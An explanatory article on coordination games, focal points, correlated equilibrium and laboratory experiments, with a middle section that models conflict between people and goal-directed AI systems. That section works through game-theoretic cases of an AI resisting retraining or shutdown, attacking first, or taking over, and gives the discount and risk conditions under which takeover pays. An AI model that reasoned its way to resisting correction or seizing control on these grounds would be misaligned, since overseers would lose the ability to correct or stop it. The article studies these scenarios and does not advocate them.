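Perhaps people choose the first option that comes to mind, and they match because their minds are alike. Ballestero and colleagues call this *primary salience*. If 40% of people think of Florida first and 15% think of each of the others, two people match a quarter of the time. A person and a machine match this way only as often as the same option comes up first for both. The language models in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* tended to choose whichever option was first on the list. Given the list above, a model that does this would choose Colorado and match only 15% of these people.

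People do better if they ask what comes to mind for others (*secondary salience*). Anyone who expects 40% of people to say Florida should say Florida too, and if everybody reasons this way they always match. *Level-k* theory divides this reasoning into steps. A level-0 player chooses by primary salience, and a player at each higher level makes the best reply to the level just below. In *cognitive hierarchy* theory, players instead expect a mixture of all the lower levels. Among similar people, one step is enough, because everyone from level 1 upwards says Florida.

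Level-k reasoning with a machine can go wrong even if each side knows the other's habits perfectly. Suppose that at level 0 people say Florida and the machine says Colorado.

| | Machine at level 0: Colorado | Machine at level 1: Florida | Machine at level 2: Colorado |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person at level 0: Florida | miss | match | miss |
| Person at level 1: Colorado | match | miss | match |
| Person at level 2: Florida | miss | match | miss |

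If a person and an AI system have different habits and each adapts to the other's, they fail to coordinate, just as they would if neither adapted. Another step of reasoning on both sides does not help. They can coordinate if one side keeps to its habit and the other knows this, which is an argument for machines with fixed and familiar behaviour.

People may also look for a rule that picks out one option clearly, even if few would have thought of that option first. Ballestero and colleagues call this *Schelling salience*. When Schelling asked people to write the same positive number, two fifths wrote 1, which he attributed partly to logic. Robert Sugden and Michael Bacharach developed the theory of *team reasoning*, which offers one explanation. A team reasoner asks "What should we do?" rather than "What should I do, given what you will do?", finds the rule that would work best if both people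 followed it, and does their part. On Schelling's map with one house, two people who follow the rule "go to the house" always meet, while two who follow "go to a crossroads" usually end up at different ones.

In the Nottingham question, a team reasoner might choose Ontario, the only option outside the United States. People trying to match mostly chose Florida, which fits level-k theory more directly. Team reasoning can also explain that choice, but only if "choose the most famous place" seemed a more obvious rule than "choose the odd one out".

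The theories disagree more sharply about the stag hunt in which stag is worthwhile only if the other hunter chooses it with probability above 2/3. If level-0 hunters choose at random, level-1 hunters choose hare, and so does everyone above them. Team reasoners choose stag because it is best for both. But a team reasoner gets nothing if their partner reasons differently and chooses hare, so a person would need grounds to think that a machine reasons as part of the same "we". If the machine is known to be committed to stag, the person can choose stag without team reasoning.

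Two copies of the same AI model may coordinate without any of this reasoning. Ballestero and colleagues prove that if two users run the same deterministic algorithm with the same input, the copies always make the same choice, so they always fail when they need to choose differently. If a call between two such agents drops and each receives only the message "call dropped", both call back or both wait. Oberlin's rule would solve this if each agent also knew who had placed the call.

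### Signals from outside

An outsider can create a focal point without any power over the players. In another of Schelling's puzzles, one person has lost $16 and another has found it. The owner has offered a reward of $2, and the finder has demanded half. They must write down their claims separately, and they lose everything if the claims add up to more than $16. A respected mediator suggests to each that the owner take $11 and the finder $5, and tells the finder that the owner has heard the same suggestion. All 15 respondents claimed the suggested amounts.

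Robert Aumann gave a formal account of such signals in 1974. In a *correlated equilibrium*, a device picks a combination of choices at random, with probabilities the players know, and recommends to each player their part. No player can gain by disobeying as long as the others obey. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) uses traffic lights as an example.

At the street crossing from the first section, a player who goes while the other yields gets 3, and the one who yields gets 1. Each gets 2 if both yield and −10 if both go. Suppose a traffic light is green for the car and red for the pedestrian half the time, and the reverse otherwise. On red, the pedestrian expects the car to go, so waiting gives 1 and crossing gives −10. On green, the pedestrian expects the car to stop, so crossing gives 3 and waiting gives 2. The same holds for the car, so both obey the light even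 though it cannot stop either of them. Each averages 2, compared with about 1.92 in the mixed equilibrium without a light, because there they sometimes collide.

The gain is larger in the Battle of the Sexes. If the couple toss one coin and both go to the football on heads and the concert on tails, each averages a payoff of 3/2. If each randomises separately, as in the mixed equilibrium, they often end up in different places and average only 2/3 each.

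Obeying the light is rational only if one trusts the other side to obey too, and the trust required depends on the colour. Let r be the probability that the car obeys. On green, crossing yields 3r − 10(1 − r) on average and waiting yields 2r + (1 − r), so crossing is better only if r is above 11/12. On red, waiting is better if the probability that the car goes is above 1/12. With these payoffs, people should heed a warning even from a fairly unreliable machine, but should accept an invitation to cross only from a very reliable one.

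The device also affects who benefits. If cars had green nine times out of ten, they would average 2.8 and pedestrians 1.2. Pedestrians would be worse off than in the mixed equilibrium without a light, but they would still do best to wait at every red light. People may therefore willingly follow a signal that is unfair to them.

A signal cannot keep prisoners silent in a prisoner's dilemma played once, because confessing remains better whatever the other does.

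Ordinary events can sometimes coordinate people as a traffic light does. Sugden describes a convention under which whoever already holds a disputed item keeps it and the other person gives way. Similarly, whoever arrives first at a crossing goes first. Lewis's definition excludes such rules because the person who gives way would prefer the other to give way also, but the rules are still stable. They require both sides to perceive the same event. If the pedestrian thinks they arrived first but the car's sensors show that the car did, both may go.

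Aumann's definition assumes that players can disobey after they see the signal. A *coarse correlated equilibrium* requires only that no player would gain by deciding beforehand to ignore the signal and always make the same choice. Players may still regret having to follow a particular recommendation once they see it. This weaker condition may be enough for a machine that has to follow the signal once installed, but not for a pedestrian, who decides again at every light.

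### When different things stand out to each player

*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* formalizes the basic difficulty of coordination between people and machines. Each player has a *salience function*, which scores each equilibrium by how much it stands out to that player. A focal point is an equilibrium with the highest score. If both players have the same function, and the same random noise breaks ties for both, there is exactly one focal point with probability 1.

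If the players' functions differ, a shared focal point is no longer guaranteed. The proof needs only two equilibria, one that stands out far more to the first player and one that stands out far more to the second. Each player aims for a different equilibrium, so they fail to coordinate. Noise does not help when the differences are this large. Two players with different functions can still happen to agree on what stands out most.

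Symmetry can restore a shared focal point. Suppose a person and a robot must meet at one of five identical doors in a row, and neither knows which side the other sees the row from. One player's leftmost door may be the other's rightmost, so neither can single out one end door. The same goes for the two doors next to the ends. The paper calls such a group, whose members stand out equally to each player, an *orbit*. Here the orbits are the two end doors, the two doors next to them, and the middle door by itself. The middle door is the only one alone in its orbit, so it can serve as a focal point even if the end doors catch the person's eye more. But both players must reason, as Schelling's parachutists did about the crossroads, that choosing an option they cannot tell apart from another is no use.

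A second condition applies when several options are each one of a kind, such as the only bridge and the only church on a map. The players must then agree on which of these stands out most, though they can disagree about everything else. Such agreement is harder to rely on with current language models, which used list order and central position in some questions where people used culture. A developer who controls the interface can make the first condition more likely to hold by giving exactly one option a mark that both the person and the model receive.

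Suppose a manufacturer puts a lamp on the front of a driverless car to tell pedestrians that it will stop. The signal has to be public, so a message on the passenger's phone would not work. Pedestrians also have to notice it, which they won't if they are looking the other way. Both sides must understand it the same way, but a green lamp could mean "you can go" or "I am going". It must also be worth following, which with the payoffs above means that the car stops more than eleven times in twelve when the lamp is on. If another manufacturer uses green for the opposite meaning, pedestrians who learn from one company's cars will misread the other's. A regulator might be able to settle the meaning just by announcing it, as in McAdams's example of driving on the right, since neither company gains from a lamp that pedestrians misread.

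## Models of conflict between people and AI systems with goals of their own

If people and an AI system with goals of its own each fear that the other will strike first, they may fight even though both would prefer peace. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that current law would put the two sides in a prisoner's dilemma. They propose giving AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue, which they think would turn the game into a stag hunt.

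The argument covers only systems that can do most kinds of paid work, have goals that partly conflict with people's, and can anticipate what others will do. It also assumes the systems have moderate power. The law would make little difference with a weaker system, because people could switch it off whatever its goals, or with a much stronger one, because it could overpower people at almost no risk to itself.

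### Why both sides might attack

In the starting game, people and the AI can each attack the other or ignore it. An attack is anything that stops the other side from pursuing its goals, so a company that retrains the AI or replaces it with a newer model counts as attacking it. The AI's payoff is listed first.

| | People attack | People ignore |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1000, 1000 | 5000, 0 |
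| AI ignores | 0, 5000 | 3000, 3000 |

The game is a prisoner's dilemma played once, so in its only equilibrium both sides attack, and each gets a third of what it would get from peace.

Salib and Goldstein argue that these payoffs arise because companies own their AI systems. If a system's goals overlap with its owner's by 40% and a replacement's would overlap by 80%, the owner has good reason to replace it. The system has good reason to resist, because it cannot achieve its goals once it is gone. The police and the government would then take the owner's side. The owner gets the benefit of a shutdown, while anyone who might help the owner shares the risk of retaliation. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that the starting game could also be a stag hunt or chicken, but they chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest of these games to escape.

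Threatening the AI with punishment would not help, because it already expects to lose everything if people get their way. A law against needlessly deleting or switching off AI systems might help. People could still exploit a system by making it work almost entirely for them, but they would have to treat it somewhat better.

| | People exploit | People ignore |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1000, 1000 | 5000, 0 |
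| AI obeys | 1500, 3500 | 3000, 3000 |

The only equilibrium is now for people to exploit and the AI to obey. It depends on people continuing to exploit the AI, because if they left it alone, its best reply would be to attack. The equilibrium is also fragile, because it requires the AI to get more than 1000 from obeying and people to get more than 3000 from exploiting, a total of more than 4000. In the starting game, a one-sided attack leaves 5000 to divide. If it left only 3999, the starting game would still be a prisoner's dilemma, but no protection of this kind could end the dilemma.

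### How trade could make peace stable

An ordinary sale is also a prisoner's dilemma if nobody can enforce it. In Salib and Goldstein's example, buyer and seller get 3 each if both keep their word and 1 each if neither does. If only one does, the side that cheats gets 5 and the other gets nothing. If a court awards damages, both get 2 when one side cheats, so each side does better by keeping its word, whether or not the other does.

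A court could enforce an agreement between people and AI systems to trade computing power for a vaccine, but not an agreement to refrain from destroying each other, because there might be no court left after a breach. Researchers have begun to test enforceable contracts on language models, though with far lower stakes.

One sale is worth much less than a successful attack, but sales can go on indefinitely, while an attack ends the game. After 1,667 rounds at 3 each, trade has earned each side 5001. If c stands for the total value of trade to each side, the game becomes:

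| | People attack | People trade |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1000, 1000 | 5000, 0 |
| AI trades | 0, 5000 | c, c |

When c is above 5000, neither side gains by attacking if the other trades, so mutual trade is an equilibrium. Mutual attack also remains an equilibrium, because each side still does best to attack if the other attacks.

Some evidence suggests that trade discourages violence between human groups. Salib and Goldstein cite a review in which about twice as many studies linked trade to peace as to conflict. They also cite an experiment in which Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. This evidence applies only partly to AI systems, because none of these human groups could copy its members or double its abilities in a few months.

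### How much trade would be enough

Salib and Goldstein write that both payoff dominance and risk dominance favour cooperation here, because its payoff is so much higher than that of conflict. Payoff dominance favours cooperation once the payoff from mutual trade, c, exceeds 5000. Risk dominance requires a higher c, as a calculation from their numbers shows. If a side expects the other to trade with probability p, its average payoff is pc from trading and 5000p + 1000(1 − p) from attacking. Trading is better only if p is above 1000/(c − 4000).

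| Value of trade to each side | Rounds needed | Belief threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 5001 | 1,667 | 0.999 |
| 5500 | 1,834 | 0.667 |
| 6000 | 2,000 | 0.5 |
| 9000 | 3,000 | 0.2 |

Between 5000 and 6000, then, trade is payoff-dominant but attack is risk-dominant. Carlsson and van Damme's result on global games implies that both sides would attack there if each had small private doubts about the payoffs. Salib and Goldstein say that only the order of their payoffs matters, not the exact numbers. The order is enough to identify the equilibria, but which of two equilibria is risk-dominant also depends on the sizes of the payoffs.

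The paper's appendix has the same problem. In its smaller example, attacking a trading partner pays 10, mutual attack pays 2 each, and three rounds of trade pay 12. The appendix describes cooperation as the only risk-dominant equilibrium, but the belief threshold is exactly 1/2, so neither trade nor attack is risk-dominant. A fourth round of trade would lower the threshold to 1/4.

Impatience makes the condition harder to meet. If each side values a payoff one round later at δ times its present value, endless trade is worth 3/(1 − δ). This exceeds 5000 only if δ is above 0.9994, and 6000 only if δ is above 0.9995. The paper's model leaves out discounting, which according to the paper would generally just mean more rounds. But if δ is below 0.9994, no number of rounds is enough. For example, if δ is 0.999, trade is never worth more than 3000.

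This requirement is easier to meet when the two sides trade more often. If they trade daily, a δ of 0.9994 means valuing a gain a year from now at about 80% of the same gain today, which doesn't take unusual patience. If they trade once a year, hardly any human institution would be patient enough. If δ is instead the chance of another round, as in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, both sides must expect trade to last more than 1,667 rounds on average.

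The result also depends on the model's rule that an attacker's total is 5000, however much it has already earned from trade. The appendix's example, which has a known last round, ends in cooperation only because of this kind of rule. In that example, two sides that have traded twice have 8 each. Trading once more brings each to 12, while an attacker ends up with 10 in total. If the attacker could keep its 8 and add 10, it would get 18, so it would attack in the last round, and by backward induction cooperation would fail in the earlier rounds too. Under that more natural rule, only the prospect of future trade can deter an attack, so c has to stay high for as long as the two sides coexist.

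### Patience and the fear of shutdown

A patient AI has more reason to trade in that model, but in Saklakov's (2026) *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, it has more reason to take over. The AI earns a reward of 1 at each step until people shut it down, which they do with probability s per step. It can instead take over, which means a one-time loss of C but lets it collect the reward forever from the next step on. Accepting human control is worth 1/(1 − δ(1 − s)) and taking over is worth δ/(1 − δ) − C, where δ is the discount factor and is higher for a more patient AI.

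With a discount factor δ of 0.99 and a 1% risk of shutdown per step, not taking over is worth about 50 steps of reward to the AI, and taking over is worth 99 − C, where C is the reward it would lose by taking over. The AI therefore takes over unless it would lose more than about 49 steps of reward. With δ at 0.9 and a 10% risk, the limit is less than 4 steps. With δ at 0.5 and a 50% risk, the AI would not take over even if it lost no reward by doing so.

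The models disagree because they assume different effects of an attack. In Salib and Goldstein's game, an attack brings a single large gain but ends a stream of income, whereas in Saklakov's it makes a stream of income safe. The two ideas can be combined by assuming that trade adds an amount g to the AI's reward at every step, and that a takeover would end this trade but would not otherwise reduce the AI's reward. With δ at 0.99 and a 1% risk of shutdown, the AI prefers peace only if g is above 0.97, so trade must nearly double its reward. If the risk is 0.1%, trade needs to add only about 9%.

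Protection from shutdown and gains from trade reinforce each other in this combined calculation. Salib and Goldstein reject protection alone as a remedy, but their proposal includes some, because an AI that could sue would have a claim against anyone who wrongfully damaged it.

Saklakov also assumes that a takeover always succeeds. If a failed attempt left the AI with nothing, the same patient AI facing a 1% risk of shutdown would attempt a takeover only if it thought the chance of success was above 51%, even if the attempt had no other downside.

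Saklakov argues that if an AI stands to gain from a takeover, or at least loses nothing by it, people will foresee this and try to shut it down first, so no peaceful equilibrium exists. If the AI would lose by a takeover, peace can be an equilibrium, though not necessarily the only one. Training could lead to the peaceful equilibrium if it produced an AI for which fighting people was worse than any other outcome, including being shut down. People's best response to such a committed player would be to trust it, if they could tell that it was committed. Saklakov thinks verifying this may be intractable in general.

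Mossakowski and Grass (2026), in *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem*, object to relying on control at all. They agree with the philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig that trying to keep a very capable AI under control could provoke the catastrophe it is meant to prevent. They propose that developers reduce control gradually, as parents do with a child. They also want to replace Nash equilibrium with other concepts, including *Berge equilibrium*, in which no player would be better off if the others chose differently. Peace is the only Berge equilibrium of the starting game above. But the concept describes players who look after each other's payoffs, and it is disputed whether an AI with conflicting goals would become such a player.

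### Law as a signal

Some theorists hold that law has little effect on conflicts between powerful parties, who follow their interests regardless of the law. Salib and Goldstein disagree, but they also argue that AI rights would be useful even if law could not change anyone's payoffs. If trade is already valuable enough, people and AI systems are in a stag hunt with or without a law, and people can signal which outcome they intend by giving AI systems legal rights.

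The paper connects this argument to work that treats coordination as one of law's main functions. It cites a later book by McAdams on the expressive powers of law, and *What Is Law?* (2012), in which Gillian Hadfield and Barry Weingast analyse legal order itself as a coordination game. A judge who thought it wise to enforce an AI's contract would achieve little if no other judge, police officer or bank treated it as binding. A statute that makes such contracts binding can serve as a focal point, because each of them can then expect the others to follow it.

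A law could also show AI systems how much people value trade, which the systems did not already know. Salib and Goldstein therefore recommend granting rights early, before AI systems are strong enough to be a threat. People could still force a weak system to work for nothing, so they would probably accept the cost of paying it only if they meant to cooperate. If paying were more profitable anyway, the law would show that too.

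The belief thresholds show when such a signal could make a difference. If trade is worth less than 5000, a signal is useless, because attacking a trading partner pays more than trading. If trade is worth 5001, the law would have to make the AI 99.9% sure of people's intentions, which would be difficult because a later legislature could repeal it. If trade is worth 9000, 20% confidence is enough. People must also be confident about the AI's intentions, but a law that people wrote gives them no evidence of those. They would have to learn them from the AI's conduct, for example over many small contracts.

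### Missing focal points

War destroys resources that the two sides could have shared, so both usually prefer some division of those resources to fighting. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2026), applies this standard bargaining model to people and AI systems. Suppose war would destroy 20% of everything and each side has an even chance of winning the rest. Each then expects 40% from war, so both prefer any division that gives each more than 40%. But if both thought their own chance of winning was 70%, each would expect 56%, and no division could satisfy them both. Goldstein thinks such disagreement is likely, because AI abilities are hard to measure and there has been no earlier war between people and machines to learn from.

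Even after a war has begun, both sides may want to limit it. Goldstein represents this choice as a stag hunt:

| | Total war | Limited war |
|---|---|---|
| Total war | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.3, 0 |
| Limited war | 0, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.4 |

Limiting the war is a side's better choice if it thinks the other side is more than 50% likely to do the same. Because the threshold is exactly 1/2, neither equilibrium is risk-dominant, and even a slight reason to expect restraint could determine which one the two sides settle on.

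Human enemies have often limited their conflicts at what Schelling described as conspicuous stopping places. An army that halts at a shoreline has chosen a line that its opponent can recognise without negotiation, whereas a line a few miles inland would be one of many. The distinctions between nuclear and conventional weapons and between soldiers and civilians work in the same way. Schelling thought such limits hold better if both sides can break them. For example, each side spares the other's cities partly to protect its own.

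Goldstein argues that a war with AI systems would lack many of these stopping places. The systems might have no cities or borders. They might have no civilians either, since any general-purpose system could join the fighting. Biological weapons would not harm them, so a mutual ban would protect only people. Their data centres may be in human cities, so attacking them would also kill residents. Even tit for tat requires each side to be able to retaliate in kind.

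Most of Goldstein's remedies are meant to create the missing symmetry. Developers could keep civilian and military AI systems clearly separate, or give AI systems bodies. Governments could give them a territory, perhaps in Antarctica, whose border would be a natural place to stop. Goldstein also takes up the physicist Leo Szilard's 1955 suggestion to publish a "price list" of retaliation. Goldstein's list would pair each human city with a particular computing cluster, so that both sides knew in advance what they would lose by destroying one.

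The price list is the most promising of these ideas because it can work even if the two sides are not alike, as long as it is public and believable. The other proposals have a drawback that the article does not resolve. A territory or state of their own would make it easier for AI systems to act together, while some of Goldstein's other suggestions, such as building systems that think in very different ways, aim to make that harder. The lack of focal points is also a stronger reason to expect a war to escalate than to expect one to start, because "no attacks at all" is a conspicuous limit that does not depend on cities or borders.

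### Changes in power

The models above hold each side's strength fixed, but AI systems are becoming more capable. A side that expects to be weaker later has a reason to attack now, and the rising side, knowing this, has a reason to attack first. Political scientists call this the *Thucydides trap*, after the historian who blamed the Peloponnesian War on the growth of Athenian power and the fear it caused in Sparta.

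Salib and Goldstein reply that the trap arises when one side's gain is the other's loss, whereas trade benefits both. This is only a partial answer, because the gains from trade must grow along with the AI's power. Suppose trade is worth 9000 to the AI, and its payoff from a surprise attack rises from 5000 to 8000 as it becomes stronger. By the same calculation as before, its belief threshold rises from 0.2 to 0.5. If the payoff from attack passes 9000, peace is no longer an equilibrium. Goldstein notes that bargaining may keep up with gradual changes, but that sudden jumps in ability are more dangerous.

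To slow the change, Salib and Goldstein would deny AI systems any right to improve or copy themselves, and would make their other rights conditional on not building up the means to harm people. They also suggest defences that would make an attack less attractive, such as an off switch, even one that works only some of the time, or a system that could cripple advanced chip production in an emergency. But Goldstein's article on war treats self-improvement and off switches as some of the hardest subjects to bargain over, because any agreement about them changes the balance of power. An AI would have to accept a permanent limit on its strength in return for rights that people could later withdraw.

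### What people would have left to sell

Trade keeps the peace only while people have something useful to offer AI systems. Salib and Goldstein expect that AI systems will eventually do every useful job better than people, but they argue that trade could continue because of *comparative advantage*. In their example, a lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour could do her own taxes in half an hour, while an accountant needs a full hour and charges $300. The lawyer still saves $200 by hiring the accountant, because half an hour of her time is worth $500.

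An AI can copy itself, so it may not be short of time, but each copy needs chips and electricity. If it is short of chips, it might pay people to maintain its servers and save the chips for work it values more. People don't need advanced chips to live, so employing them uses little of what the AI needs most. This argument fails if the AI is short of energy, because people need energy too. The paper accepts that an AI in that position would do best to seize the power supply and let people starve, but suggests that a more capable AI might remove the shortage, for instance by developing fusion power.

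Because of comparative advantage, an AI can gain more by trading with people than by leaving them alone, but it might gain still more by taking what they have. If the AI's gain per round fell from 3 to 0.3, trade would be worth more than an attack only if it lasted at least 16,667 rounds or δ were above 0.99994. People might still gain a great deal from trade, but that wouldn't preserve the peace if the AI preferred to attack.

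### Treating each side as one player

These games model people and AI systems as one player each, though both sides consist of many actors. Salib and Goldstein reply that copies of one AI with the same goals may well act as a single player, and that the first very capable system may discourage investment in others. Goldstein adds that AI systems would not need a government to fight a war, since loosely organised groups have fought many civil wars.

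These replies are less convincing for the human side. Suppose 100 companies and governments could each start a conflict, and each independently refrains with probability 99%. The chance that all of them refrain is only 37%. With trade worth 6000, where the threshold is 50%, the AI would do best to attack, even though each actor is almost certain to be peaceful. With trade worth 9000, it would still do best to trade.

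Salib and Goldstein rely on law to keep the human side united, since most companies, judges and police officers follow it by default. But law must also give companies a reason to take part. AXRP's *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025), a podcast interview, raises the question of whether companies could profit from making AI systems that have rights. A company that expects to lose control of a system's earnings might not build it, or might keep its abilities just below the level at which rights begin.

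### Whether people would keep their word, and whether rights add to the danger

People could grant AI systems rights now and withdraw them later. Salib and Goldstein think this unlikely for contract and property rights because people would profit from keeping them. They point out that foreign companies and immigrants often cannot vote, yet few governments tax them so heavily that their property becomes worthless. But one of their footnotes contains a counterexample, in which the Portuguese Inquisition seized the assets of wealthy merchants of Jewish descent. The Inquisition decided on the seizures and gained from them, even though they hurt the country as a whole by stifling its trade and making foreigners reluctant to do business there.

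A more basic objection is that an AI could use its earnings to become powerful enough to win a war. Salib and Goldstein accept that this could happen with a moderately powerful system if rights let it grow so strong that it no longer feared people or needed to trade with them. They would ban such a system from investing in weapons or political influence and from improving itself without human oversight, with larger penalties for violations that brought it closer to that level of power. Property rights could make these penalties a deterrent, because an AI without rights has nothing to lose.

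They also argue that rights cannot make conflict more likely, because without rights both sides would attack anyway. At worst, rights would delay the conflict and make it more destructive. That argument depends on the starting game being a prisoner's dilemma. If it is a stag hunt, which they admit is possible, people and AI systems might stay at peace without new rights, and granting rights could end that peace by letting an AI grow rich enough to win a war.

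## What people do in coordination experiments

Belief thresholds and public signals can decide an outcome only if people respond to them. Economists have tested this since about 1990, mostly by paying students to play coordination games on separate computers. Risk dominance is a rough guide to what people choose. But groups with identical payoffs often end up at different equilibria, and outsiders can sometimes move a group from one to another.

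### Groups that depend on their weakest member

The best-known of these experiments, which John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil published in 1990, used the *minimum-effort game*. In groups of 14 to 16, students at Texas A&M University each chose an effort from 1 to 7 without talking to the others. In each round, a student earned 60 cents, plus 20 cents for each unit of the lowest effort in the group, minus 10 cents for each unit of their own effort (Crawford 1991, *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results*). The game is a stag hunt with more players and more options, and any effort that everyone shares is an equilibrium. Each student earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and 70 cents if everyone chose 1, but a student who chose 7 while someone else chose 1 earned 10 cents.

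The first choices varied widely, and then effort fell. Within ten rounds, 72% of the students were choosing an effort of 1, the worst of the seven equilibria for everyone. A student who moves from 1 to 2 gains 10 cents if everyone else does the same and loses 10 cents otherwise, so moving pays only if the chance that all the others will move is above one half. A single partner therefore needs to be only more than 50% likely to move, but if there are 15 others who choose independently, each must be more than 95% likely to.

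Crawford points out that evolutionary stability, an idea from biology, fits the slide well, while the usual refinements of Nash equilibrium cannot explain it because all seven equilibria satisfy them. If everyone chooses 7 and one student drops to 6, that student's earnings fall from $1.30 to $1.20, but everyone else's fall to $1.10, so the student who dropped is now the best paid in the group. Copying the most successful player would therefore lead people away from the better equilibrium, whereas in the two-player stag hunts discussed earlier it leads them to it.

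Pairs did better, but only if they stayed together. According to the survey *When and Why?* by Devetag and Ortmann (2006), two people who played repeatedly with each other reached the highest effort, while people who got a new partner each round did not. The belief threshold was the same in both versions, but the chance to influence the partner differed. Crawford notes that only the fixed pairs seemed to choose with that influence in mind.

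Van Huyck and colleagues also tried removing the cost of effort for a few rounds. By the fifth round, 96% of students chose 7. When the cost returned, 84% were choosing 1 within five rounds. Earlier rounds mattered much more in a second game, where payoffs depended on the median effort of nine people, so one person could not pull the others down. Those groups mostly stayed at the median from the first round, which was neither the best equilibrium nor the safest one.

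Several teams have repeated the minimum-effort experiment, with groups as small as six, and found the same collapse. Devetag and Ortmann nonetheless conclude that coordination failure is probably the exception, both in the laboratory and outside it. They point to experiments where longer play or cheaper effort improved the outcome. In one, people chose among 101 effort levels over twice as many rounds, and their effort gradually rose. This is good evidence that the collapse depends on the design, but weaker evidence about workplaces and markets, where mistakes may cost far more than a few cents and nobody guarantees a long series of low-stakes trials.

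### How much trust people will risk

Russell Cooper and colleagues gave pairs a simpler choice in 1992. The safe option paid 800 points whatever the partner did, while the risky one paid 1,000 if both chose it and nothing otherwise. The belief threshold was therefore 0.8, and the great majority played safe. In an experiment published in 1990, the same team added a third option that always paid less than another option. Few people chose it, but its payoffs still affected which equilibrium pairs reached. A third option can therefore affect how people play, as well as reverse a theoretical prediction as in Weidenholzer's example.

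Battalio, Larry Samuelson and Van Huyck (2001) then showed that the threshold cannot be the whole explanation. They used three stag hunts with the same threshold, 0.8, but players lost more by making the wrong choice in some than in others. In all three, a pair of stag hunters got 45 each and a lone stag hunter got nothing. The percentages come from a later analysis by Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim (2020), *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games*. Those in the first row also include people who played an equivalent game in another experiment.

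| Payoff to a lone hare hunter | Payoff to each of two hare hunters | Expected loss from stag at even odds | Stag in round 1 | Stag in round 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 12 | 4.5 | 75% | 71% |
| 40 | 20 | 7.5 | 70% | 55% |
| 35 | 40 | 15 | 53% | 31% |

Hare is the risk-dominant choice in every row. People moved towards hare much faster when they lost more by hunting stag at the wrong time, as one would expect if they respond to the size of a loss and not just to which choice is better.

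Dal Bó and colleagues combined data from eight experiments with 970 participants. In games where stag was not risk-dominant, the share of people choosing it by the eighth round ranged from 0% in some sessions to 100% in others. Most of these games had thresholds between 0.67 and 0.8, so Dal Bó and colleagues ran a new experiment with a wider range. In its main version, 70 Brown University students saw sixteen stag hunts on the screen at once and played them for 15 rounds, with a new partner each time. Two stag hunters always got 90 each and two hare hunters 60 each, while the payoffs for hunting alone varied. Here are eight of the sixteen games:

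| Lone stag hunter gets | Lone hare hunter gets | Belief threshold | Stag in round 1 | Stag in round 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 85 | 0.91 | 40% | 9% |
| 40 | 85 | 0.80 | 60% | 50% |
| 20 | 65 | 0.62 | 47% | 20% |
| 10 | 45 | 0.53 | 43% | 19% |
| 20 | 45 | 0.47 | 59% | 40% |
| 10 | 25 | 0.43 | 63% | 57% |
| 30 | 45 | 0.40 | 74% | 80% |
| 40 | 25 | 0.24 | 84% | 97% |

Players choose stag more often as the threshold falls, and the differences between games grow with experience. But the share choosing stag does not change sharply at one half, where risk dominance switches from hare to stag. The game with a threshold of 0.80 even ended with more stag hunters than the one at 0.47, perhaps because a failed attempt at stag still paid 40. Groups playing the same game also differed widely. In the game with a threshold of 0.43, one session ended with more than 90% of players choosing stag and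 another with less than 20%.

The number of games students played at once also affected their choices. When 134 other students played one stag hunt per round instead of sixteen, they chose stag more often, and did so at high rates in a game with a threshold of 0.62. Dal Bó and colleagues suspected that this was because sixteen games were harder to think about, but a single game with five options instead of two produced the same high rates. They suggest that context affects coordination. If so, a threshold measured in one setting may not carry over to another.

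Aversion to risk does not seem to explain people's caution. In another version, each point raised a player's chance of winning $35 instead of the amount of money they earned, which in theory makes people indifferent to risk. Players behaved almost exactly as before. Mohammadi and colleagues' artificial agents switched equilibria when their attitude to risk changed, but people's caution seems to come from doubt about each other.

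The same measure also helps predict cooperation in repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Dal Bó and Fréchette examined fifteen such experiments in 2018, treating the choice between grim trigger and permanent defection as a stag hunt. Cooperation was rare when the threshold for grim trigger was above one half, and became more common the further the threshold fell below that. In the prison example with four rounds on average, grim trigger is worth following if a prisoner thinks there is at least a one-third chance that the other is following it too, so these results suggest that prisoners would stay silent fairly often.

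### Focal points and small conflicts of interest

People coordinate more successfully when no option is riskier or better than another. Judith Mehta, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden (1994) put the same questions to two groups of students. One group could give any answer, while the other earned money for matching a partner. Asked to name a flower, 35% of the first group and 67% of the second said "rose". Asked for a day of the year, 6% of the first group and 44% of the second chose 25 December. The second group must have been looking for an answer that others would also find, because both groups would have answered alike if people had just given the first answer that came to mind.

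How people look for a focal point is less clear. Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues (2010), in *Explaining Focal Points*, compared the two main theories in two experiments, one in Amsterdam and one in Nottingham. Cognitive hierarchy theory predicts that people will choose the options that are most popular when nobody is trying to match, while team reasoners may choose the odd one out. The Amsterdam results strongly supported team reasoning, and the Nottingham results supported cognitive hierarchy theory. Bardsley and Ule (2017), in *Focal points revisited*, later tested the simpler idea that each player makes the best reply to a partner who chooses at random, and their results contradicted it. People probably reason differently in different coordination games.

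Even a small conflict of interest makes focal points much less effective. Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (*The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, 2008) asked people to imagine meeting a University of Chicago student at either the Sears Tower or the AT&T Building across the street. In one version, each player would receive $100 if they met at either place. In another, one would receive $100 and the other $110, and the building determined who got more. A second game replaced the buildings with the letters X and Y and paid $5 to each player, or $5 to one and $6 to the other. People often matched by choosing the more prominent label when the payoffs were equal, but many pairs failed to match when the payoffs were even slightly unequal.

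According to Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2019), a payoff difference of 2% was enough to push coordination below chance. Two people choosing between two options at random would match half the time, so confusion alone would not explain this. Matches fall below half only if people in one role lean towards one option and people in the other role lean towards the other. Level-k theory can explain this pattern, since each player may be trying to predict a partner who is tempted by the larger payoff. Unequal prizes also seemed to make coordination harder in Schelling's earlier coin puzzle. Most people in both roles chose heads, but randomly paired players would have matched only 58% of the time, compared with 75% when the prizes were equal.

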